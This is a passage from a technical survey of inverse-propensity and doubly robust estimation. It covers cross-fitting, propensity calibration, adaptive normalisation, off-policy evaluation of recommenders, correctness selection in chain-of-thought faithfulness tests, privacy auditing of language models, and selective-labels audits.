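Liu, Kudela and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimation and Inference for Longitudinal Win Probabilities with Ordinal Outcomes*, show how much cross-fitting can matter. They simulated two treatment groups over six visits and estimated the probability that a random treated patient does better than a random untreated one, averaged over the visits. The true value was about 0.586. They combined a correct propensity model with a decision tree that overfitted the outcomes. With 5,000 patients and no cross-fitting, AIPW was 0.082 too low on average, and none of its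 95% confidence intervals contained the true value, compared with 95.0% of them under five-fold cross-fitting. When both models were simple and correctly specified, cross-fitting made little difference.

An analyst using TMLE can target the predictions separately in each fold or once for all folds together. With separate targeting, each adjustment depends on fewer units with small propensities. In Liu and colleagues' simulation with the weakest overlap and 5,000 patients, even with correct propensity and outcome models, TMLE's coverage was 51% with separate targeting and 90% with joint targeting. AIPW's coverage was 95.5%.

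### Confidence intervals when one model stays wrong

If the propensity model settles on wrong values while a flexible outcome model slowly approaches the truth, one factor in the AIPW bias stays the same size, and the bias shrinks only as fast as the outcome model improves. The estimate still converges to the right answer, as double robustness implies, but its confidence interval narrows faster than the bias shrinks. Cross-fitting does not solve this. Mark van der Laan showed in 2014 that TMLE has the same weakness, and proposed a repair that Benkeser and colleagues simplified in 2017. *drtmle*, the guide to a software package that implements both versions, explains how they work.

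The repair uses two small regressions:

e(X) = the average of Y − m̂(X) among observed units with the same π̂(X)

p(X) = the share observed among all units with the same π̂(X) and m̂(X).

The procedure then adjusts both fitted models repeatedly until three equations hold, at least approximately:

Σ [T/π̂(X)] (Y − m̂(X)) = 0

Σ (T/π̂(X) − 1) e(X) = 0

Σ T [(p(X) − π̂(X)) / (p(X) π̂(X))] (Y − m̂(X)) = 0.

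The first is the ordinary TMLE equation. The second requires the weights to balance e(X), the part of the outcome that the predictions still miss. It matters when the outcome model is wrong, since otherwise e(X) is zero and the equation already holds. The third matters when the propensity model is wrong, since otherwise p(X) equals π̂(X).

The main models may need hundreds of covariates, but e(X) depends on one number and p(X) on two, so an analyst can estimate them fairly quickly even if one of the main models stays wrong. Benkeser and colleagues replaced p(X) with two regressions that each use only m̂(X), which should be easier still to estimate. They were surprised to find that adding the left sides of the extra equations to AIPW does not give the same protection, so TMLE is the better choice for this purpose. The guide still recommends trying to get both models right, because the intervals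 are then narrower.

If both models are simple regressions with a fixed number of coefficients and only one is wrong, the estimate still converges at the usual rate, but the usual standard error can be too large or too small. In Liu and colleagues' simulations it was too large, partly because the usual formula does not account for the precision gained by estimating a correct propensity model. When the outcome model left out a covariate, the usual intervals with 5,000 patients covered the truth 100% of the time for AIPW and 99.2% for TMLE. A correction that accounts for how the analyst fitted the models brought these figures to 95.3% and 95.5%.

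### What a calibrated propensity is

Flexible learners often rank units well but give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, or too close to the middle. A propensity model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that the lender approves 30% of the applicants to whom the model gives 0.3. Let γ(X) be the average true propensity among units with the same fitted value. Klaassen and colleagues split the mean squared error of the fitted propensity into two parts:

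E[(π̂(X) − π(X))²] = E[(π̂(X) − γ(X))²] + E[Var(π(X) | π̂(X))].

The first part is the calibration error, which recalibration can remove. The second arises because the model gives the same value to units whose true propensities differ. For the lender's fitted values of 0.7 and 0.3, the calibration error is 0.01 and the second part is zero. Changing 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.2 corrects the model completely. If the lender instead gives everyone a propensity of 0.5, the calibration error is zero, but the second part is 0.09 and the estimate is still 0.14.

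Isotonic regression is a common way to recalibrate. It finds the non-decreasing function of the fitted propensity that is closest to the observed selection in squared error. When units are grouped by fitted value, the analyst starts with the share selected in each group. Wherever that share falls as the fitted value rises, the analyst merges the neighbouring groups and uses their joint share, repeating this until no falls remain. The table shows an example with 500 applicants in groups of 100.

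| Fitted propensity | Approved | Recalibrated | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 | 0.07 | 50 | 14.3 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 0.07 | 10 | 14.3 |
| 0.30 | 34 | 0.34 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 82 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.22 |

The original weights add up to 743, and eight people account for 400 of that. The new weights add up to 500, and within each merged group they add up to the number of applicants in that group. Wang and Zhou's subclasses have the same property, but isotonic regression sets the boundaries from the data.

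If the true propensity rises on average with the fitted one, the error of isotonic regression in estimating γ(X) shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3). That is fast enough for double machine learning with an equally good outcome model, as long as the second part of the error also shrinks quickly. Platt scaling, a popular alternative, fits a logistic curve to the scores. It is steadier in small samples because it has only two coefficients, but it fully corrects the probabilities only if the distortion follows a logistic curve.

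### Calibrating the weights

Lars van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, point out that good probabilities can still give bad weights. If a model gives 0.01 to units with an average propensity of 0.02, the squared calibration error is 0.0001, the same as for giving 0.50 where the truth is 0.51. But the first error doubles the weights and the second changes them by 2%. They therefore measure calibration by

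E[(γ(X)/π̂(X) − 1)²],

which is 1 for the first error and 0.0004 for the second.

To reduce this error, they look for a non-increasing function of the fitted propensity, α, that minimises

Σ (Tα² − 2α).

In a group of N units of which k are observed, the sum is kα² − 2Nα, which is smallest at α = N/k, the inverse of the share observed. The two kinds of calibration therefore give the same weights for isotonic regression, and ordinary software can compute them. The weights differ for Platt scaling and most other methods. Van der Laan and colleagues also prove, without assuming any particular shape for the propensity, that the calibration error of their weights becomes small.

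The recalibrated weights balance every function of themselves. So if the analyst computes e(X) from the recalibrated propensities, the second equation of the 2014 repair holds without further adjustment. In a companion paper, van der Laan and colleagues also calibrate the outcome model and obtain confidence intervals that are valid if either model is right.

If the lender approves none of the lowest-scoring applicants, their recalibrated propensity is zero and their weight is infinite. The weighted sum does not use these weights, because it includes only approved applicants. Van der Laan and colleagues replace them with the largest finite weight, or require every group to contain at least one observed unit. The replacement keeps the calculation finite but does not solve the overlap problem. The approved applicants' weights add up to less than n, and nobody in the weighted sample represents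 the group with no approvals.

### Whether recalibration helps in practice

Experiments show that recalibration can help, but their results differ on which models benefit. According to Klaassen and colleagues, Deshpande and Kuleshov reported large improvements in 2023, including for logistic regression. Gutman and colleagues, who used Platt scaling, found clear gains for boosted trees and other tree-based models but very little for logistic regression. Deshpande and Kuleshov's tests included data with hidden confounders. Recalibration only adjusts scores computed from the recorded covariates, so any gain on such data must come from better use of those covariates.

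Ballinari and Bearth (2024), in *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, found that calibration improved double machine learning most when selection into treatment was strong. But their estimates were unstable in small samples. They fitted and calibrated the propensity model on separate folds, which left less data for each step. Klaassen and colleagues also attribute the instability to isotonic regression's poor behaviour at the lowest and highest scores, and recommend limiting extreme propensities after calibration.

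Van der Laan and colleagues avoid the loss of data by pooling the cross-fitted propensities from all folds and calibrating them once. Klaassen and colleagues compared several ways of splitting the data. In their simulations, calibration reduced the variance of estimators that use inverse propensities and reduced the bias of IPW, even in small samples. With a suitable split, it did not worsen results where the uncalibrated estimates were already good.

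*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recalibrates outcome predictions in the same way, to estimate a mean from a small labelled sample and predictions for many more cases. In large samples, no other non-decreasing transformation of the predictions gives a lower variance than isotonic calibration. This improves precision but does not correct for selective labelling.

### Estimating the weights directly

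The loss Tα² − 2α can also replace the propensity model altogether. Let α(X) be a candidate for the weight function. Its mean squared error among observed units is

E[T(α(X) − 1/π(X))²] = E[Tα(X)² − 2α(X)] + a constant.

The middle term simplifies because T averages π(X) among units with the same covariates, which cancels the 1/π(X). The unknown propensity remains only in the constant, which does not depend on α. An analyst can therefore train a neural network or another flexible model to minimise the average of Tα(X)² − 2α(X) without inverting an estimated probability.

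This is Riesz regression. The name comes from a theorem about functions that turn one kind of average into another. Here 1/π(X) is the function for which

E[T α(X) h(X)] = E[h(X)]

whatever h is, so it turns averages over observed units into averages over everyone. Chernozhukov and colleagues use the idea in "automatic" debiased machine learning, which extends it to other targets.

If α(X) is a linear function of the covariates, minimising the loss gives Σ (Tα(X) − 1)X = 0. This is the balance equation with linear instead of logistic weights. For the lender with three grades of applicant, the correct weights are 1.25, 1.25 and 5, but the best linear ones are 0.96, 2.40 and 3.85. When the middle grade has the most errors, the linear weights give an estimate of 0.215, which is further from the true 0.16 than the 0.182 from balanced logistic weights. The weight of 0.96 also implies a propensity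 of 104%, which is impossible.

Estimating the weights directly avoids the errors magnified by inverting estimated propensities, but it still needs a model that can represent the true weights. Van der Laan and colleagues note that few standard packages support the loss it uses, which may push analysts towards simple models. Even weights from neural networks or boosted trees can be badly calibrated.

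### Dividing by a mixture of n and the sum of the weights

Khan and Ugander returned to an older question: what to divide the weighted sum by. Let S be the weighted sum of the observed outcomes and W the sum of the weights. In 1954 Trotter and Tukey briefly considered the family

S / [(1 − λ)n + λW].

Setting λ = 0 gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and λ = 1 gives the Hájek estimator, but λ can also be negative or greater than 1. With known propensities, the variance in large samples is

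(Var(Y) + E[((1 − π(X))/π(X)) (Y − λμ)²]) / n.

It is smallest when λμ equals

c = E[((1 − π(X))/π(X)) Y] / E[(1 − π(X))/π(X)],

an average outcome that gives most influence to units with small propensities. If outcomes tend to be high where propensities are low, c exceeds μ and the best λ is above 1 (for a positive μ). For the lender, c is 0.288 and λ is 1.44.

The best λ depends on μ, which is what the analyst wants to estimate. Khan and Ugander start with the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, use it to calculate λ, use that λ to calculate a better estimate, and repeat. With probability approaching 1 as the sample grows, the repetition leads to a simple formula:

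S/n + ĉ(1 − W/n),

where ĉ estimates c by weighting the observed units. They call this adaptive normalisation. With the true propensities and the lender's sample of 110 type B approvals, it gives 0.2005, compared with 0.205 for Hájek's estimator.

The formula is also a regression control, known in simulation work as a control variate. The average weight W/n should be 1, so any departure from 1 is a known error. The formula subtracts the part of the outcome's error that a regression on this known error predicts, and c is the slope of that regression. Equivalently, the formula is AIPW with the same predicted outcome, ĉ, for every unit.

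With known propensities, the adaptively normalised estimator's large-sample variance is never larger than that of the Horvitz–Thompson or Hájek estimators. It equals Hájek's only if the outcome is uncorrelated with (1 − π(X))/π(X), and Horvitz–Thompson's only if c is zero. For the lender, the standard deviation falls only from 0.0247 with Hájek's estimator to 0.0244.

Khan and Ugander tested the method on data from 2,896 Swiss municipalities, drawing each with probability proportional to its total area. The table gives the RMSE over 100,000 samples.

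| Outcome and expected sample size | Horvitz–Thompson | Hájek | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooded area, 50 | 68.4 | 95.3 | 61.5 |
| Wooded area, 250 | 27.8 | 39.3 | 23.1 |
| Industrial area, 50 | 2.51 | 2.52 | 2.45 |
| Industrial area, 250 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Large municipalities have more woodland and were more likely to be in the sample, so Hájek's estimator did worst on wooded area. In simulations of treatment effects with 500 units, adaptive normalisation had more bias than Hájek's estimator but a smaller mean squared error. Because of this bias, its confidence intervals covered the true effect slightly less than 95% of the time. Khan and Ugander warn that in small samples with poor overlap, the bias may outweigh the gain.

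They also applied the method to the correction term in AIPW. This reduced the variance and improved coverage in finite samples, though it makes no difference in large samples if both models approach the truth. The gain was largest in Khan and Ugander's earlier simulations with known propensities and a badly wrong outcome model.

### Adaptive normalisation under a wrong propensity model

The variance guarantee does not hold when the propensity model is wrong. It can fail even when the analyst estimates the propensities with a correctly specified logistic regression. Khan and Ugander show that the adaptive estimate may then have a larger or smaller variance than the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, and they recommend a doubly robust method in that case.

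Under a wrong model, the bias in large samples follows from the formula:

Cov(r, m) + (E[r] − 1)(μ − c),

where c is now the value that ĉ approaches with the wrong propensities. Adaptive normalisation therefore leaves the covariance as it is and replaces the scale error with one that depends on the gap between μ and c. The table compares the three estimators for some of the lender's wrong models. The true error rate is 0.20.

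| Fitted propensity, A and B | Sum of weights | Horvitz–Thompson | Hájek | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.129 |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 1,500 | 0.35 | 0.233 | 0.201 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 905 | 0.157 | 0.174 | 0.181 |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 1,200 | 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.156 |

Adaptive normalisation does well in the second and third rows but overcorrects in the first, where every weight is twice as large as it should be. Unlike Hájek's estimator, it can also give values outside the range of the observed outcomes. A sum of weights far from n is therefore a reason to fix the propensity model before using adaptive normalisation. The adaptive version of AIPW is safer because it remains doubly robust. Its extra term disappears in large samples if either the propensity model or the outcome model is right.

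### Four learners compared, May 2026

Das and colleagues compared four ways of estimating propensities, using each in three estimators. Two were logistic regression and random forests, whose IPW results appeared earlier. The others were linear discriminant analysis, which assumes normally distributed covariates in each group, and support vector machines, which fit a boundary between the groups. They set fitted propensities below 0.025 to 0.025 and those above 0.975 to 0.975. The table gives the RMSE for 200 units with weakly correlated covariates and a true effect of 2.

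| Estimator and propensity model | Both right | Propensity wrong | Outcome wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPW, logistic | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| IPW, discriminant analysis | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| IPW, random forest | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| IPW, support vector machine | 0.66 | 1.51 | 0.66 | 1.51 |
| AIPW, logistic | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| AIPW, discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
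| AIPW, random forest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| AIPW, support vector machine | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Regression | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

In this table, "right" means only that the analyst used the right covariates. The simulated selection followed a logistic curve and the outcome was linear, which favours logistic regression for the propensities and ordinary regression for the outcome. The random forest's IPW estimate had been too high, so it improved when Das and colleagues removed two confounders and the omission lowered it, though it still averaged 2.31.

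AIPW did better than IPW with every learner and in every column, but it could not fully make up for poor propensities. When the outcome model was wrong, regression averaged 2.26. AIPW reduced this to 2.07 with logistic propensities but only to 2.20 with random forests, which removed about a quarter of the bias. Das and colleagues describe AIPW as unbiased in this setting, which does not fit the random-forest result.

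They also analysed two medical studies. In a randomised trial of HIV drugs with 654 participants, every combination gave an estimated improvement in CD4 count of 0.34 to 0.43 standard deviations. Randomisation had already made the groups similar, so the choice of method hardly mattered. They then compared a year's cognitive change in 842 people with impairment or Alzheimer's disease and 399 people without. The IPW estimates showed significantly greater decline in the first group with all four learners, but the AIPW intervals all included zero. Agreement between propensity learners is weak evidence that an estimate is right, because all four depend on the same covariates and the same overlap.

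Das and colleagues present the last column of the simulation, where AIPW worked with both models wrong, as support for double robustness. However, the two models left out different confounders, so each confounder was in at least one of them. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, both models left out the same covariate, and the estimates stayed near 0.44 when the truth was 0.586. Neither cross-fitting nor five times as many patients brought the estimates closer.

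## Evaluating recommenders and language models from selected data, 2015–2026

Companies that run search engines, advertising platforms and recommender systems want to know how well a new version would work before they release it. Their logs record how users responded to the items the old version chose, but not how users would have responded to other items. This is the same missing-outcome problem, but software often makes its choices at random with recorded probabilities, so the propensities may be known. Evaluations of language models can also involve selection, for example if researchers score only the questions that a model answered correctly. In that case, the researchers have to estimate the propensities.

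### A learner that avoids the logged actions

Suppose an advertising system showed a certain ad with probability 0.2, and a new version would show it with probability 0.6. Each logged appearance of the ad gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted average of the logged outcomes estimates how the new version would have done. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the new policy always picks the same ad, the weight is 1/π when the log contains that ad and zero otherwise, as in ordinary IPW.

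Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, found a serious fault in inverse-propensity weighting when a learning algorithm searches for the policy with the best estimate. The weights depend on the policy, so the algorithm can improve the estimate by changing the weights instead of choosing better actions.

In a version of their example, each input is a number from 1 to 100 and there are 100 possible actions. The loss is 0 if the action matches the number and 1 if it does not. The old policy chose actions uniformly at random, so every propensity is 0.01. If a new policy never chooses the action logged for each input, every record gets a weight of zero. The new policy's estimated loss is then 0, the same as the true loss of a perfect policy, even if the new policy is nearly always wrong.

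Subtracting 2 from every loss should not change which policy is best, but minimizing the estimated loss then favors repeating the logged actions instead of avoiding them. If the logged inputs are all different, a policy can repeat every logged action, which gives each record a weight of 100. Its estimated loss is −100 or lower, although no policy can have a true loss below −2. Swaminathan and Joachims call both faults "propensity overfitting".

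Their remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights, as in Hájek's estimator. Suppose a policy takes each logged action with probability 0.0001, which gives every record a weight of 0.01. If 99% of the logged actions were wrong, the plain estimate of the policy's loss is 0.0099, but the normalised estimate is 0.99. The learner therefore gains nothing by making all the weights small, and the estimate stays within the range of the logged losses. The normalised estimate can still favour policies that give the most weight to records whose losses are low by chance.

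The normalised estimate is undefined for a policy that gives every logged action zero probability, because it becomes 0/0. Swaminathan and Joachims avoid this in their learning algorithm, Norm-POEM, by considering only policies that give every action some probability. In their tests on several classification problems, Norm-POEM consistently did better than learning with the plain estimator.

In *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, London, Buchholz and colleagues extended normalisation to systems that show several items in order. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes the self-normalised estimator as a standard tool but argues for additive corrections instead. Khan and Ugander's adaptive normalisation is an additive correction, and its advantage depends on knowing the propensities.

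### Ratings that users chose to give

People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so low ratings are scarce. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) regards showing a film to a user as a treatment and uses IPW to estimate how accurately a system predicts ratings.

They tested the method on a completed version of ML100K, a film-rating data set, so they knew every user's rating of every film. They revealed about 5% of the ratings at random, with probabilities chosen to reproduce the distribution of ratings in the original data. The table gives the average error, in stars, of five artificial sets of predictions. Where there are two numbers, the second is the standard deviation over 50 samples.

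| Predictions | True error | IPW | Normalised IPW | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some 1-star ratings predicted as 5 | 0.102 | 0.102, 0.007 | 0.102, 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Some 4-star ratings predicted as 5 | 0.026 | 0.026, 0.000 | 0.026, 0.000 | 0.173 |
| One star too low, with 1 predicted as 5 | 2.579 | 2.581, 0.031 | 2.579, 0.012 | 1.168 |
| Random errors, larger for low ratings | 1.306 | 1.304, 0.012 | 1.304, 0.009 | 0.912 |
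| Only 3s and 4s predicted | 1.320 | 1.314, 0.015 | 1.318, 0.005 | 0.387 |

The plain average ranks the first two sets in the wrong order because it includes few of the 1-star ratings that the first set gets badly wrong. Both weighted estimates are close to the truth for all five sets. Normalising helps most with the third set, in which every prediction is off by at least one star, and makes no difference to the first, in which most predictions are exactly right. This agrees with the variance formulas, in which normalising removes the part of the variance that comes from outcomes far from zero.

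Schnabel and colleagues also trained a recommender by weighting each observed rating's squared error by 1/π. Normalising these weights would not change which model fits best, because they are the same for every candidate model. In the problem Swaminathan and Joachims studied, the weights changed with the candidate model.

The estimates in the table rely on known propensities. When users choose what to rate, the probability of seeing a rating may depend on the rating itself, and an analyst cannot learn that relationship from the ratings people gave. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, notes that existing methods usually assumed the ideal propensities were given. It calls evaluating estimated propensities an open problem for the more complex kinds of selection.

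Doubly robust recommenders depend less on the propensities, but Li, Zheng and Wu (2022) showed in *StableDR* that the bias and variance are unbounded as the fitted propensities approach zero. Their method keeps both bounded, even when its predictions of the rating errors are inaccurate. It updates the propensity, error and rating models in turn. Like the bounded estimators of a mean, it can still have a large bias if the propensity and error models are both wrong.

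### What estimating the propensities costs

In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) measured how much accuracy an analyst loses by estimating the propensities. The August 2026 benchmark evaluates rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as making a retention offer to the 20% of customers most likely to respond. Li simulated the logs from public and synthetic data, so the exact propensities were known, and kept them at or above 0.02 so that no correct weight exceeded 50.

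The table gives the average RMSE as a fraction of the true value for the two data sets where that value was known exactly. The last column gives the share of test settings across all five data sets in which the bias of plain IPW exceeded 10%.

| Source of propensities | Regression | Doubly robust | IPW | Normalised IPW | IPW over 10% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 6.3% |
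| Boosted trees | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.349 | 0.069 | 62.8% |
| Logistic regression | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.137 | 0.054 | 46.3% |
| One rate for everyone | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.219 | 0.103 | 37.2% |

Estimating the propensities multiplied the error of plain IPW by 1.9 to 4.9. The most flexible model increased the error most because it produced larger weights. The largest weight in a setting was typically 11.8 with boosted trees, compared with 2.1 when everyone had the same propensity. Normalising removed most of the increase in error. With boosted trees, the normalised estimator's error was a third higher than with exact propensities, which suggests that the error in plain IPW was mainly one of scale.

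The doubly robust estimates hardly changed because the outcome model was already accurate, as the results for regression show. When Li used cruder outcome models on the synthetic data, the error of regression rose from 0.036 to 0.099, while the doubly robust error rose only from 0.037 to 0.049. Only one model was made worse in each test, so the tests do not cover the case in Kang and Schafer's simulation, where both models were wrong.

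Li regards the failure rates for IPW as coming from a hard case. The old policy's choices depended on a score that was difficult to reconstruct, and even the best estimated propensities correlated at only 0.30 with the true ones. A company with a simpler old policy could probably estimate its propensities much better.

Doubly robust estimates can be too high when an analyst learns a treatment rule and evaluates it on the same data, because the rule tends to treat people whose outcomes happened by chance to be better than expected. In the benchmark, this made the estimates too high by 24% on the synthetic data and 7% on a partly simulated data set about infants.

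Cross-fitting the outcome model made the bias 36% and 18% larger, respectively. An outcome model fitted to the same people partly reproduces their lucky outcomes, which leaves small prediction errors. A cross-fitted model doesn't reproduce them, so its errors are larger and mostly positive, and the doubly robust correction adds them to the estimate. Learning the rule itself on some of the data and evaluating it on the rest reduced the bias by 92% and 69%, but the estimate then describes the learning procedure instead of the particular rule learned from all the data.

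### Effective sample size and how it misleads

Analysts often judge their weights by the effective sample size, which in Kish's formula is

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of observed units if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. Suppose a lender approves 400 applicants of type A, each with a weight of 1.25, and 100 of type B, each with a weight of 5. Its effective sample size is 1,000²/3,125, or 320. If it instead approves only ten applicants of type B and gives each a weight of 50, the effective sample size falls to 39.

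The formula measures how uneven the weights are, but not whether they are correct. If the lender uses a propensity of 0.5 for everyone, all its weights are 2 and its effective sample size is 500, the highest possible for 500 approvals, but its estimate is still the unweighted 0.14.

Li tested whether a low effective sample size, as a share of the whole log, predicts that IPW will fail. Li scored the check by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The check scored 0.85 with exact propensities, 0.84 with boosted trees and 0.54 with logistic regression. With the same propensity for everyone, it scored 0.05, meaning it almost always ranked the failures as safer.

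A new rule agrees with the logged action for only some people, and the other records get a weight of zero. The effective share of the log is therefore the proportion of matching records multiplied by a measure of how even their weights are. When everyone has the same estimated propensity, the weights are nearly even, so the effective share mainly measures how often the new rule agrees with the old policy. In the benchmark, the two agreed most often where the old policy's true propensities were most extreme, which is also where a constant estimate was least accurate. The settings with the highest effective share, 0.663, also had the largest IPW error, 0.467.

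The check can rank the risks well even when most of the estimates are poor. With boosted trees it scored 0.84, yet IPW was off by more than 10% in 63% of settings. The check was also much better at comparing different logs than at identifying which of several rules an analyst could evaluate reliably from one log. When comparing rules within one log, the median correlation between effective sample size and error was only −0.11.

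### Scoring stated reasoning only when the answer is right

Language models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and researchers want to know whether the answer depends on it. One test changes an intermediate step and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Some studies apply such tests only to problems the model originally answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measures how much this selection matters.

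Pan and Pan tested the model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems, each with several linked operations. In a separate run, they changed one intermediate value and checked whether the model gave the correct new answer. A program could calculate that answer for every problem, so they knew the result for the whole population. The model responded correctly to the change in 50.7% of all the problems, but in 58.1% of the 515 it had originally solved.

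The difference of 7.4 percentage points equals the covariance between the two kinds of success divided by the share of problems solved, as in the lender's example. Pan and Pan then estimated the chance of solving each problem from its number of operations and weighted each solved problem by the inverse of that chance. With a logistic propensity model, the normalised estimate was 0.564, which closed 23% of the gap. When they used the actual share solved at each number of operations, it was 0.555, which closed 34%.

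The second set of weights exactly reproduces the success rate at every number of operations, so no other propensity model based on that covariate alone could do better. The logistic curve's wrong shape therefore accounts for about 0.9 points of the error, and differences among problems with the same number of operations account for the other 4.8 points. Among problems with eight operations, for example, the model responded correctly to the change in 50% of those it had solved and 41.5% overall.

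The effective sample size did not reveal this problem. It was 472 with the logistic weights, close to the 515 solved problems, and the largest weight was only 3.83.

Pan and Pan found gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points in three other models, though two of these gaps could be due to chance. All the main results come from arithmetic, and the gap may differ in size for reasoning in ordinary language. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every problem when the correct response to the change is known, which makes the weights unnecessary.

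### A privacy audit without retraining

A language model may reveal whether a particular document was in its training data. Auditors usually test for such leaks by training a model several times, or once with a random selection of documents included. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues developed a method for models that have already been trained in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026). The auditor uses the model's behaviour to try to distinguish documents known to have been in the training data, called members, from documents known not to have been.

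Without random selection, members and non-members may differ for reasons other than membership. If the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, vocabulary alone may distinguish them, even if the model leaks nothing about membership. The propensity here is the probability that a document with given features is a member.

The auditor randomly discards some of the guesses about membership instead of weighting documents by the inverse propensity. In one version of the method, the chance of keeping a guess is the smaller of π̂ and 1 − π̂ divided by the larger. The auditor always keeps a guess about a document with a propensity of 0.5, but keeps one at 0.8 a quarter of the time and one at 0.99 about 1% of the time. No document can dominate the result, and the expected number of guesses kept serves as an effective sample size.

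The audit produces a lower limit on the leak, so it is safer for the fitted propensities to err toward 0 or 1 than toward 0.5. If they are too close to 0 or 1, the auditor discards too many guesses and may miss a leak. If they are too close to 0.5, the auditor may attribute differences between the two groups to the model. An estimated average generally has no safe direction of error, because weights that are too large or too small can bias it upward or downward.

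Cebere and colleagues express the leak as a number μ, where zero means the model reveals nothing about membership. They audited the small language model GPT-2-small at three points during fine-tuning, using text from a second model as the non-members. The ranges cover the results from six propensity models.

| Stage of fine-tuning | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 37 | 0.725 | 0.172–0.211 |
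| Epoch 75 | 1.399 | 0.498–0.577 |
| Epoch 150 | 1.856 | 0.670–0.758 |

The corrected limits rise steadily with training and differ much less between propensity models than between stages. The true leak is unknown here, but in a simpler simulation with a true μ of 2/3, the uncorrected audit eventually exceeded 2/3 as the groups became more different. The corrected audits never did.

The audit also needs overlap between members and non-members. When the members were Enron emails and the non-members were a collection of spam research emails, the propensity models could tell the groups apart almost perfectly, and the corrected limit fell to zero. Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the propensity model so that critics can look for differences it missed. Even if critics find none, the model could still be wrong.

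### Probabilities that the evaluator sets

An evaluator who decides at random which cases to check does not need a propensity model. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, applied this idea to companies that use a language model to score customer-service transcripts. The automated score F is cheap but may be biased, while a human reviewer's score Y is accurate but expensive. They estimate the average human score as

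(1/n) Σ F + (1/n) Σ (T/π)(Y − F),

where T = 1 if a human reviewed the transcript. This is the AIPW formula with the automated score as the outcome model. The evaluator sets and records π before each review, so the propensity cannot be wrong and, as in a designed survey, the estimate has no bias however poor the automated scores are.

Suppose the automated scores of 1,000 transcripts average 0.80. The scores are too high by an average of 0.30 for 200 difficult transcripts and 0.05 for the other 800, so the true average is 0.70. The company reviews each difficult transcript with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.05, which yields about 100 difficult transcripts and 40 others. The average error among these 140 is 0.23, and subtracting it from 0.80 would give 0.57. Weighting each error by the inverse of its transcript's review probability, 2 for difficult transcripts and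 20 for the others, gives a total error of 60 + 40 = 100, or 0.10 per transcript, and an estimate of 0.70.

Ao and colleagues prove that, for a given number of reviews, the estimate is most precise when the probability of review is proportional to the typical size of the automated score's error. In their simulations, this rule cut total costs by about half compared with reviewing transcripts at a uniform rate. They also used the method to choose among several systems for classifying support tickets. They identified the best system in all 40 trials and reduced the cost of human review by 90%.

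Every transcript must have some chance of review, and the reviewers have to complete the reviews they are assigned. If they skip the hardest transcripts, the recorded probabilities no longer match the chance that the company receives a score for each transcript, so it has to estimate the propensities.

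## Auditing predictions when outcomes are known only for selected people, 2017–2026

An evaluator who sets the review probabilities knows the propensities, but someone auditing a model for a court, bank, hospital or child-protection agency usually does not. Judges decide whom to release, lenders whom to approve and doctors whom to test. These decisions determine whose outcomes the auditor can see, so the auditor must estimate the propensities from the records. Audits often compare groups of people, and a propensity model that is wrong for one group can make a fair model look unfair.

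### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) used bail decisions as its main example. A model predicts whether a defendant will fail to return to court, but an auditor can check the prediction only if a judge released the defendant. Released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, just as approved applicants are not a random sample of all loan applicants.

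*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a medical version of the problem to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on "verification bias", which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease. Doctors order tests for patients they suspect are ill, so a model's accuracy among tested patients may be a poor guide to its accuracy among everyone who comes to the hospital.

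Child welfare is slightly different because the agency can see what later happens to every family, whether or not call workers decide to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. But an investigation may change what happens, so the records of investigated families can't be used to measure the risk of leaving them alone. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the common difficulty that the data come from the decision system the new one is supposed to improve.

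Weighting can correct for this selection only if there is overlap and no unmeasured confounding. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) doubts that assuming overlap is often reasonable here, because the cases that decision-makers find easiest to refuse never get a label. The audits below also assume that the recorded covariates explain the decisions, which *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) criticises as a limitation of this literature.

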